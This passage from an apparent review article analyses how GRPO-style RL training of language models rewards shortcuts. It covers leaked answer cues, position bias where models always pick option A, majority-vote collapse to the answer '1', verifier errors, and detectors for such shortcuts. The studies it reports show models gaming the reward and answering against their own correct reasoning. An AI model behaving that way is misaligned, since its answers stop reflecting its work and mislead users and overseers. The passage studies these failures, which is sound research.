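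Response length can also reinforce copying, because copied answers are usually short. The original GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its length, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, favours short correct responses over long ones.

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, compared two ways of using hints. One always gave the model the full reference solution during training. The other, adaptive hinting, revealed a little more of the solution each time the model failed a problem and a little less each time it succeeded. With constant full hints, training reward rose quickly but validation reward without hints was poor. Early in training, the model's responses were often only a few tokens long. Phan and colleagues then tested both models on MMMath, a set of mathematics problems, with three kinds of prompt:

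| Test prompt | Trained with constant full hints | Trained with adaptive hints |
|---|---|---|
| Question and correct solution | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Question alone | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| Question and shuffled solution | 20.4% | 25.5% |

The evidence that constant hints did harm is in the middle row, where the first model, trained with them, scored 4.8 points below the second. The first model's 61.6-point drop when the solution was removed doesn't show harm by itself, because models do better when they are given the solution, and the second model dropped 55.4 points without it. Phan and colleagues also read the last row as a sign that adaptive hints make a model harder to mislead. That is doubtful, because the shuffled solution lowered each model's score by about 13 points compared with the question alone.

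### A cue disguised as a question number

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained clean and shortcut-taking versions of the same small models on the same task. Their mathematics training set had 20,194 difficult questions, and GRPO sampled five rollouts for each. The clean model saw ordinary prompts, while the shortcut-taking model saw each question numbered with its correct answer, so a question whose answer was 39 became question 39. They trained the shortcut-taking model until its reward exceeded the clean model's. They did the same with 400 programming questions, but put the correct answer at the start of the prompt without comment, which is closer to an outright hint.

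The shortcut-taking model's reward rose well during training, but the model failed when the cue was missing or misleading. One response suggests how this can happen. The question was how many students in a class of 93 take only mathematics, given that 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language. Without the cue, the model correctly worked out 39. It then answered 28 instead, writing that this would fit better "based on typical problem constraints and options", although the question had no options.

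If a policy followed the cue when it was present and otherwise solved problems as well as before, its held-out accuracy without the cue would stall at the starting level. Here the habit of looking for a cue overrode a correct solution, and habits like that can push accuracy below that level.

Real cues are seldom as reliable as this one, but training still favours following a cue wherever that succeeds more often than the policy's own attempts. For example, a label that is right 70% of the time is worth following on questions the policy solves half the time, but not on those it solves 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues planted their cue and trained until the model used it, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training prompts contain such cues.

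They also trained a model with ordinary prompts and a faulty verifier, which accepted the correct answer or any multiple of 5. Asked for the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶, this model found the two contributions, 1 and 15, but answered 15 instead of 16. Its reward also rose above the clean model's, so a leaking prompt and a faulty verifier could not be told apart from the reward curve. Removing the cue from the prompt exposes the leak, but detecting the faulty verifier requires checking the answers with a better scorer.

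Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably catch either fault. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick out shortcut responses from their text. On responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with hidden cues, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 for mathematics and 0.38 for code. A better sign is how early the model settles on its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts the reasoning off at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures the reward it would get. A model that copies can earn the reward after very little reasoning. Zhang and colleagues instead measure, after each step, how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the start of its answer, which needs no answer key or verifier.

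| Detection method | F1, mathematics | F1, code | Time per mathematics question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the reasoning | 0.622 | 0.384 | 0.18 s |
| Reward after shortened reasoning | 0.902 | 0.658 | 3.82 s |
| Concentration of answer probabilities | 0.904 | 0.748 | 0.35 s |

The labels behind these scores may be noisy. Zhang and colleagues call a response a shortcut if the model answers correctly with the cue and incorrectly without it. If responses are sampled at random, a policy that ignores the cue and solves a question half the time will still produce that pattern in a quarter of pairs. Sampling several responses to each version of the prompt would give cleaner labels. All three detectors are mainly useful when nobody knows what the cue is, since anyone who knows can remove it and test again.

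### When training with hints transfers

Hints help on hard problems because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout fails. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a hint. A group of eight unhinted rollouts has a 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8% chance of containing at least one success. If four of the eight rollouts get the hint, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 77%. Whether the policy can later solve the problem without the hint depends on how training uses the correct responses.

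Phan and colleagues studied this in a simulation where every problem is a chain of choices, each with 16 options. Hard problems include four choices on which the policy starts with no preference, so at first it gets all four right once in 65,536 attempts on average. The reference solution recommends an option at every step, but its recommendation is always wrong for three of the eight kinds of hard choice. The policy can also skip the chain and pick one of 100 final answers, and the full solution reveals which is correct. All accuracies below come from tests without hints, after three passes over the training problems.

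| Training method | Hard training problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full hints, reward given in the hinted prompt | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive hints, reward also given in the hinted prompt | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Full hints, correct responses relearned without the hint | 71.2% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive hints, all hinted responses relearned without the hint | 18.7% | 12.8% |
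| Adaptive hints, correct responses relearned without the hint | 99.5% | 99.5% |

"Relearned" means the program takes a response the model wrote with a hint and trains the model to produce that response from the original question. The program keeps a correct response only if all the unhinted attempts at that problem failed.

Rewarding the policy only in the fully hinted prompt left its accuracy at 1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 100 answers. Its accuracy on easy problems was also 1%, whereas ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% on them. Relearning the full-hint responses without the hint raised the policy's accuracy on the hard training problems to 71.2%, but only by memorizing their answers, so it didn't help on new problems. What the policy learned from adaptive hints with a correctness check transferred to both the unhinted prompt and new problems. Reference solutions are sometimes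 wrong, and without the check the policy learned their wrong steps too.

Adaptive hints with reward in the hinted prompt may have scored low partly because training was short. By the end, the policy assigned more probability to correct solutions of hard problems, but not enough to complete them. Longer training might have produced some transfer.

Phan and colleagues also prove a condition under which relearning helps on the question it uses. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the policy's chance of solving that question without a hint before and after the update. Let Δ*L* be the reduction in the training loss on the correct hinted responses, and *D*₀ the divergence between those responses and the correct ones that the policy would have written without a hint. Then

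$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ge \Delta L-D_0$$

Relearning is therefore guaranteed to help if the loss falls by more than the initial mismatch, which is easier when the hinted responses resemble the policy's own responses. But the guarantee covers only the question used for training, as the 71.2% and 1.0% in the table illustrate. To help on new questions, the response must also contain steps that those questions share. This is easy in the simulation because the same eight kinds of hard choice recur, and about seven accepted responses per run were enough. Ordinary mathematics problems share steps less consistently.

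The gains with real models were smaller but still substantial. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with adaptive hints and tested it without them. It averaged 26.8% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% after ordinary GRPO and 16.1% before training. The hints may not account for the whole gain, because the hinted prompt also included the model's previous attempt and the verifier's feedback on it. On a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, a different model scored 36.7% after training with feedback alone, close to the 40.0% it reached when training also included solutions.

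### The same question in different words

Template dependence is easiest to isolate when the scorer can't misread an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to act in two text-based worlds by choosing from a list of possible actions, so the models had no answer format to get wrong. They wrote four versions of the prompt that gave the same information in a different order or style. They define prompt overfitting as a significantly higher expected reward with the version used in training than with at least one other version.

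On household tasks, two models trained with one version of the prompt template succeeded more than 90% of the time with that version, up from at most 45% before training. Rewording the template cut their success rate by more than 30%. The trained policy had also learned very little about the household, as its accuracy on questions about which object suits a task rose only from 48.7% to 49.0%.

Aissi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations. Before reinforcement learning, a model with 780 million parameters had representations of two different situations described in the same style with a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is the maximum. Its representations of the same situation described in two styles had a similarity of only 0.469. Training hardly changed these figures (0.997 and 0.458). Reinforcement learning therefore didn't cause the separation by style,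 although it may have built on it.

These models were small even for 2024, and the drops are smaller in larger, newer ones. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven and eight billion parameters to answer questions about images. In one experiment, they trained with GRPO on a single template and tested on an increasing number of templates. Accuracy on questions like those in training was 49.5% with one test template and 47.7% with five or more. This 1.8-point loss is only slightly above the 1.5 points they treat as the smallest difference their ablation experiments can detect.

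A small loss can still wipe out what training gained. The next table averages their results over seven sets of test questions.

| Model | Gain from GRPO, training template | Gain from GRPO, other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.1 points | +0.5 points |

On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, GRPO raised the older model's accuracy from 43.0% to 48.1% when it was tested with the template used in training. With other templates, the trained model scored 41.4%, a point below the untrained model.

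The trained model's results need to be compared with the untrained model's. In another test, Tang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions from the MathVista collection into open ones, and the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 48.5 points. The untrained version lost 47.0, so nearly all of the drop came from the harder task rather than from reinforcement learning.

Training reward can't be used to detect template dependence, because it contains no information about unseen templates. Tang and colleagues prove this with two policies that behave identically, and perfectly, on every training template. On a new template, one policy answers in the requested format while the other keeps using its old format. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the new template makes up 30% of test prompts, their test scores differ by 0.3. Some of the points GRPO lost in the experiments may have been for correct answers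 in a place the scorer didn't check. This can't explain the results of Aissi and colleagues. Tang and colleagues found that training on several templates reduced the average loss for the older model, though it also has drawbacks.

### Templates that lower the starting point

The training template can also make a base model look much worse than it is. Liu and colleagues raised this in March 2025, when many groups were trying to reproduce the rapid gains that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. They argue that a template that doesn't suit a model can destroy its reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. Some of the early rise in reward therefore comes from recovering ability the model already had.

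Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.7 points lower with the Qwen mathematics template than with no template. If it is trained with that template, the first 11.7 points it gains may only restore the accuracy it already had without one. If the held-out test is equally hard but uses no template, its score can stay flat during this recovery while training reward rises, even though the policy has neither overfitted nor found a cue. If training and test both use the unsuitable template, both scores rise and the recovery looks like new ability.

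The same effect may account for much of the gain that Wang and colleagues got from training on a single question, which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6%. Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with no template and no training. About two thirds of the gain falls between 36.0% and 61.8%, though the comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different decoding settings. The 61.8% score also makes it less surprising that the model reached 65.0% when it was rewarded only for giving readable answers.

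No template is best for every model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answered questions most consistently without one, and suggest that Qwen's developers trained them on questions and answers joined as plain text. Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer the question, rather than continue its text, with a suitable template.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) later found, in *RLPR*, that the choice of template can affect the whole course of training. They tested two methods that need no verifier, each with three templates. Both methods base the reward on the probability that the policy itself gives to the reference answer after its reasoning, so the template can affect both the response and, directly, the reward. VeriFree, the older method, uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. RLPR averages them instead, so one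 unlikely token matters less. If the token probabilities change from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

With Qwen2.5-3B, VeriFree's average score over seven benchmarks was 8.0 points lower at step 400 with one of the templates, while RLPR performed about equally well with all three. The lower score came with VeriFree's own template, even though that template had worked better for VeriFree than RLPR's template in an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model. The two methods also differ in other ways, including an extra fine-tuning term in VeriFree, so averaging the probabilities may not fully explain RLPR's stability.

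A template can prevent almost all learning. Phan and colleagues tried a template that required a two-billion-parameter model to write an image description, a rationale, numbered steps and a final answer under separate headings. Reward stayed nearly flat, and responses reached almost 400 tokens. With a simpler template that asked only for reasoning and a boxed answer, reward rose and responses shrank to fewer than 100 tokens.

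Tang and colleagues offer an explanation for such slow starts. A verifier that requires both the right format and the right answer gives the same zero for a mistake in either. If a share *f* of responses have the right format and, independently, a share *c* have the right answer, the proportion of the variation in reward that reflects correctness among properly formatted responses is

$$\frac{1-c}{1-fc}$$

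If a policy finds the right answer 70% of the time, formats 20% of its responses properly, and is rewarded only when it does both, then about 35% of its unrewarded responses have a wrong answer, assuming correctness and formatting are independent. The rest are correct but badly formatted. Once the policy formats 95% of its responses properly, about 90% of the unrewarded ones have a wrong answer. Early training with an unsuitable template can therefore mostly teach format, even when the reward includes no separate points for it.

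## What if training answers are distributed differently from test answers?

A policy can earn reward without reading the question if one answer is correct often enough. Suppose option A is correct for a share *P* of the training questions and a share *Q* of the test questions. A policy that always answers A earns an average reward of *P* in training and scores *Q* on the test. If A is always correct in training and a four-option test spreads correct answers evenly across the options, *P* is 1.0 and *Q* is 0.25. This gap can arise without verifier errors or memorized questions. The policy would also earn full reward on new questions if A were always correct.

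This is an extreme case of answer-distribution mismatch, a difference between training and test in how often each answer, option position or answer type is correct. In milder cases, a policy solves some questions and gives one default answer to the rest. If it solves a share *s* of questions regardless of the correct option's position, its success rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*P* in training and *s* + (1 − *s*)*Q* on the test, where *P* and *Q* are how often the default answer is correct on the remaining questions. The table uses *s* = 60% and a shuffled test.

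| Training questions with A correct | Always answers A: training, test | Solves 60%, otherwise A: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25%, 25% | 70%, 70% |
| 40% | 40%, 25% | 76%, 70% |
| 70% | 70%, 25% | 88%, 70% |
| 100% | 100%, 25% | 100%, 70% |

With the fallback, test accuracy stalls at 70% no matter how skewed the training answers are. Accuracy falls only if the policy answers A to questions it could have solved.

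GRPO pushes a policy towards A because an update on one question also affects the others. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, analyse a simplified policy in which each answer has a bias term that all questions share. One update changes the term for A in proportion to the summed advantages of the rollouts that answered A. Suppose that the policy is equally accurate wherever the correct option stands and that its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options. The push towards A is then σ on a question where A is correct and −σ/3 on one where it is wrong, where σ is again the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Averaged over the training set, this gives

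$$P\sigma-(1-P)\frac{\sigma}{3}=\frac{4}{3}\left(P-\frac{1}{4}\right)\sigma$$

The pushes toward and away from A cancel when A is correct a quarter of the time. When A is correct 40% of the time, the net push toward A is a fifth of what it would be if A were always correct. *WildSci* (2026), which trains models on multiple-choice science questions, reshuffles the options on every pass through the data so that models can't memorize positions.

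Skewed answers also occur naturally, as in text classification, where one label is often much more common than the rest. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that GRPO over-predicted the most common class and collapsed on MIMIC, a set of hospital records, unless each batch had a balanced number of examples from each class.

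### How many answers are possible

Even when every answer is equally common, the number of possible answers determines how often a random guess earns reward.

| Equally likely answers | One guess is right | At least one of eight guesses is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 90% |
| 21 (integers from −10 to 10) | 4.8% | 32% |
| 201 (integers from −100 to 100) | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

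With four options, guessing almost always produces a mixed group and therefore an update. With 1,000 integers it almost never does.

An update that rewards lucky guesses also penalizes unlucky ones, so frequent lucky guesses alone don't teach a policy to guess. As with cues in the prompt, training favours guessing only where it succeeds more often than reasoning. With four balanced options, guessing has the advantage only on questions that reasoning gets right less than 25% of the time. If A is correct for 70% of the training questions, the threshold for always answering A rises to 70%, so training can favour this shortcut even in much more capable policies.

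### Ten models trained with every answer at A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested the extreme case. They turned GSM8K word problems into four-option questions, using GPT-4.1-mini to write three wrong options for each based on common mistakes. This gave 1,266 training questions and a separate test set of 135. One version of the training set shuffled the position of the correct option, and the other always put it at A. The two versions were otherwise identical, and every label was correct.

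Ten models were trained with GRPO on each version, using up to three random seeds. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward had one part for using the required tags and one for choosing the correct letter. All the tests used shuffled answer options. The A-rate is the share of test questions on which the model chose A.

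| Model | Training answers | Test accuracy | A-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | shuffled | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | always A | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | shuffled | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | always A | 0.26 | 0.99 |

A policy that chooses A 94% of the time would get about 94% of the training questions right, because the answer is always A. The gap between Llama's training and test accuracy was therefore probably about 63 points. The margin of error for 135 questions is about 8 points.

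If A was correct for 25% of the test questions, a policy that chose A 94% of the time could score at most 25 + 6 = 31%. Llama scored 31%, so it was apparently right nearly every time it chose another answer. This calculation is approximate, because with only 135 questions, random shuffling could easily move A's share of correct answers a few percentage points away from 25%. It still suggests that Llama could do far more of the arithmetic than its score implies.

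The models' written reasoning supports this. In one problem, the first juice box costs $4, the second costs $5 more than the first, and the third costs $7 more than the first. The task is to find the difference in price between the second and third. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on problems whose correct answer was always option A, correctly worked out prices of $9 and $11 and a difference of $2, which was option D, but then answered A, which was 3.

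Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured its frequency in two ways. A numeric check compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and a language model judges whether the reasoning supports the correct solution. Both rates are shares of all test questions.

| Model | Shuffled training: numeric, judge | Always-A training: numeric, judge |
|---|---|---|
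| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2%, 11% | 29%, 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0%, 6% | 19%, 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5%, 2% | 16%, 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2%, 2.5% | 2%, 5% |

The true rates are uncertain, because the two measures differ more than threefold for Qwen2.5-3B. The numeric check misses sound reasoning that ends with another number. The judge may overcount decoupling, since it found it in 31% of responses from the smallest Gemma model even after shuffled training. But both measures rise sharply for the first three models, which would be hard to explain if training had only destroyed their ability to calculate.

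The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and low A-rates despite the same training. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B learned the shortcut and is larger than Qwen2.5-7B, which didn't. A more likely explanation is that a model gets little push towards the shortcut if it already chooses the right option. When a model is right 98% of the time, only 15% of its groups of eight answers include both right and wrong ones and so produce an update. At 70%, 94% of groups do. Mishra and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the formula above, in which the push is proportional to σ.

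The training schedule may also have made the shortcut of always choosing A unusually easy to learn. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, answered before reasoning in the second, and reasoned before answering in the third. A model that has to choose a letter before calculating anything will often be wrong, so the shortcut would earn the most reward early in training. Models that reasoned from the start might have learned it less often.

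### The habit outside mathematics

The preference for A carried over to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 50 biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 24% to 32% of these questions after shuffled training and on 72% to 80% after always-A training, depending on the seed. Even with only 50 questions, the difference is far too large to be sampling error.

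They also asked the models to help choose a career, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B, and sampled 50 responses from each model. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of responses after always-A training, compared with 4% both before training and after shuffled training. After they swapped the two options, it never chose killing. The model had learned to prefer a position and showed no sign of preferring violence. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of responses choosing killing rose from 4% to 26%, while for most of the larger models it stayed near zero.

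Further training on shuffled answers only partly removed the habit. After 200 more GRPO steps with the same reward, Qwen2.5-3B's decoupling rate returned almost to zero by both the numeric check and the judge, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's was still 18% by the numeric check and 25% by the judge. Results were worse on MMLU, where two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions, and two Llama-3.2-3B runs did so on 76% and 72%. On the career question, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of responses when it was option A. A recovered score on mathematics questions like those in training is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut is gone.

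GRPO may slow the recovery. If a policy answers A 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain another answer. In the rest, every rollout gives the same letter, so the correctness reward produces no update even though the training answers are now shuffled. If the policy answers A 94% of the time, 39% of groups contain another answer. This may be one reason Llama-3.1-8B's numeric decoupling rate recovered to about 1% while Qwen2.5-1.5B's stayed high.

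### Short answers in open-ended mathematics

Ordinary mathematics problems aren't multiple choice, but many have small whole numbers as answers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers to 7,399 MATH training problems by form. It calls a form bounded if a random answer of that form is right at least about 0.5% of the time.

| Bounded form | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess is right |
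|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Choice from a listed set | 0.6% | 20% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Together these forms cover 56% of the problems, but guessing would still rarely succeed. A policy that knew the form of every answer and guessed at random within it would score about 1.5%, and always answering "2" would score 2.69%. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems. The paper gives that figure as the score from picking among the ten at random, but a random pick would succeed only about 2% of the time, because only one of the ten can be right for any given problem.

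Wang, Basu and colleagues argue that GRPO nevertheless teaches guessing, because it gives a rare success a very large advantage. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87, whether the answer came from reasoning or luck. The calculation is correct, but on MATH a guess can beat reasoning only on problems the policy almost never solves.

Their experimental evidence is also thin. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with GRPO and with a modified rule that gives every success the same advantage. On SAT-Math, a multiple-choice test, the modified rule scored 71.9% and GRPO scored 65.6%. All the reported SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably had 64 questions and the two rules differed by only four correct answers. Each score also came from the best checkpoint of its run.

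In one of their examples, the GRPO-trained policy correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 below the number itself is 18,107, then chose the wrong letter. This resembles the juice-box response, and Wang, Basu and colleagues attribute it to rewarded guessing. But hardly any of the MATH training problems are multiple choice, so training can't have rewarded many lucky guesses. Very small models also make such mistakes for other reasons. The always-A experiment is much better evidence that reward can separate a model's choice from its reasoning, because its two training sets differed only in the position of the correct option.

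Answer types can also differ between training and test. For example, DAPO's training set contains only integer answers, while about 36% of the answers in the MATH training set are fractions, expressions or other non-integers. A policy that had learned to answer only in integers could get at most about 64% of problems like those in MATH right, however well it reasoned. This is an extreme case, and training on integer answers may well reduce accuracy much less in practice.

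### Different answers or different questions?

The always-A experiment moved the answers but kept the questions the same. Usually, a test set differs from the training set because it covers other topics or is harder. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies these differences. It uses numerical representations of the questions to estimate how far two training collections are from six test sets, and one of its two measures also takes difficulty into account. Neither measure compares how often each answer is correct. The paper also doesn't compare training reward with accuracy, so it can't show that a mismatch makes the two diverge.

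One of its results suggests that these distances leave out something important. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained separately on each collection with the same method, and its two scores on MATH-500 were almost the same (76.3% and 76.5%). On AMC it scored 60.9% after training on one collection and 49.5% after training on the other, although the two were about equally far from AMC by the measure that includes difficulty (0.204 and 0.206). The collection that led to the higher AMC score included DAPO's integer-only problems, so the form of the answers may have mattered. But the collections differ in many other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

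Splitting test accuracy by correct answer helps to distinguish a shift in the answer distribution from a shift in difficulty or topic. If a policy has learned to favour option A, it does well on questions where A is correct and badly on the rest, and most of its wrong answers are A. A harder test or an unfamiliar topic usually lowers accuracy whichever option is correct.

The split also predicts how large a drop the answer frequencies alone should cause. Let acc(*a*) be the accuracy on fresh training-like questions whose correct answer is *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the share of test questions with that answer. If nothing else differs, test accuracy should be

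$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\text{acc}(a)$$

Suppose a policy gets 95% of questions right when A is correct and 60% when another option is. If A is correct for 70% of the training questions, the policy's accuracy on new questions of the same kind is 84.5%. On a shuffled test, where each of four options is correct equally often, it should be 68.8%. If the policy actually scores 60%, the change in answer frequencies accounts for 15.7 points of the drop, and topic, difficulty or some other difference accounts for the other 8.8. This method fails for the always-A training set because it has no questions from which to estimate acc(*a*) for the other options.

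When questions aren't multiple choice, the kinds of answers tend to change with difficulty. Wang, Basu and colleagues found that 69.2% of the easiest MATH problems have bounded answers, compared with 45.9% of the hardest. A harder test therefore also has fewer small, guessable answers. Separating the two effects requires test sets that match in difficulty but differ in their kinds of answers, or the reverse.

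### The right number without the right solution

When training and test answers are drawn from the same small range, a policy may improve on both without learning to solve the problem. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzles where they could check for this. In the scheduling puzzle, the model is given start and finish times for a list of activities and must find the largest set that doesn't overlap. In the subsequence puzzle, it must find the longest series of increasing numbers that can be picked from a list without changing its order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3.

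The lists had 5 to 16 items, and training and test lists had different lengths. Every puzzle had exactly one best solution, so the experimenters could check which items the policy chose as well as how many. A list of 16 items has 65,536 possible selections, but the number of items in a nonempty selection can take only 16 values.

They first rewarded only the size. For each test puzzle they drew 256 responses, then scored the commonest size and the commonest selection.

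| Puzzle and model | Size correct | Selection correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, untrained | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling, rewarded for size | 68% | 34% |
| Subsequence, rewarded for size | 58% | 8% |

On the scheduling puzzle, the policy got much better at finding the actual schedule, although it earned no reward for doing so. On the subsequence puzzle, it soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short final answer. It found the right length more often than the untrained model but remained poor at finding the subsequence. Neither training reward nor held-out accuracy would have revealed this problem, because both depended only on the length.

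Alam and Rastogi conclude that the policy had learned heuristics. They tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise. The features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's answers (*R*² = −0.002) and 74% after training on length. However, some of the features were themselves rough calculations of the right length, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved every puzzle. The features predicted answers even more closely (78% and 84%) for policies rewarded for the selection, which were much better at finding the subsequence. The low selection score is therefore stronger evidence of heuristics than the match between features and answers.

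Rewarding the selection made guessing much less likely to succeed. When the reward required an exact match, the share of correct selections rose to 42% on the subsequence puzzle and 72% on scheduling. The scheduling policy still didn't follow the standard method, which starts by sorting activities by finish time. Its responses often opened with a list presented as sorted, but only about 2% of responses contained a fully correct one. The policy may have used another working method or corrected the order without writing it down, so a badly sorted list is poor evidence of how it found its schedules.

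### A majority vote that settled on 1

A policy can learn to give the same answer to every question, even if that answer is seldom correct, when the reward doesn't depend on an answer key. To avoid the cost of answer keys, some training methods sample a group of responses to each question, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every response that gives it.

*TRUER* (2026) gives an example with 32 responses. Eighteen give the same wrong answer, ten are correct, and four give other wrong answers. The most common wrong answer wins the vote, so its 18 responses each get an advantage of +0.88, while the ten correct responses each get −1.13. The update therefore makes the correct answer less likely to win the next vote.

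Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per question, giving each rollout one point for agreeing with the majority and another for a readable boxed answer. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, almost the maximum of 2, while the accuracy of the rollouts against the true answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Accuracy on separate validation problems also fell nearly to zero. By the end, nearly every rollout answered "1" whatever the question, and "1" is the true answer to about 2.4% of the problems. This is the constant-answer policy from the start of this section, except that here the majority vote gave it almost full reward.

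The model converged on "1" even though "2" is correct slightly more often. This could happen because the true answers didn't affect the reward. An answer that gets slightly more votes than the others early on becomes more probable on every question, and so gets still more votes. Once all eight rollouts agree, their advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the model. If one rollout gives a different answer, that answer is outvoted and becomes less likely.

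Most of the change was in the final answer. One response correctly found that a graph has vertical asymptotes at −2/3 and −1 and that their sum is −5/3, but then gave 1 as its boxed answer. Training penalized moving away from the original model at each token, and changing a few answer tokens incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a whole chain of reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing how strongly the reward affected the answer tokens. Training stayed stable when the reward's effect on those tokens was a quarter of its usual strength, but accuracy gradually declined at half strength and quickly collapsed at three quarters.

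Ye and colleagues also prove, for their simplified policy, that a constant answer is a stable end point of training by majority vote. The proof covers only policies that start close to that end point, so it doesn't establish that every run will reach it. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, improved from 76.3% to 79.8% on the validation problems before declining, but still scored 75.1% after ten passes through the training set.

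## Which verifier errors does training amplify?

Most RLVR runs, unlike training by majority vote, have an answer key, and their verifiers judge most responses correctly. Training amplifies the remaining errors when some behaviour reliably triggers them and earns more reward than an honest attempt at the question. Random errors mostly slow learning.

### Error rates and J

The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response. The false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that it rejects a correct one. Let *r*\* be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r̃* be the reward the verifier gives. A wrong response earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One line passes through both points:

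$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The slope, J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is Youden's index, the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses. If ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, so J = 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves a learning signal scaled by J.

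Averaging over rollouts gives the same linear relation between training reward and true accuracy. With these rates, an increase in accuracy from 30% to 60% raises training reward from 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 to 0.62. Verifier errors can therefore make training reward rise without a rise in true accuracy only if the error rates change during training or J is negative.

### What random errors do

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or other features of the response. Random errors keep ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ constant, but a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, which changes these rates.

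Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does under random errors. In the simplest version of their theory, the policy's accuracy *c* on a question changes at the rate

$$\dot c=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, more slowly if J is small. When J is zero, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward, and accuracy does not change systematically. When J is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average, and accuracy falls towards zero.

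Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each row below shows the average of five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
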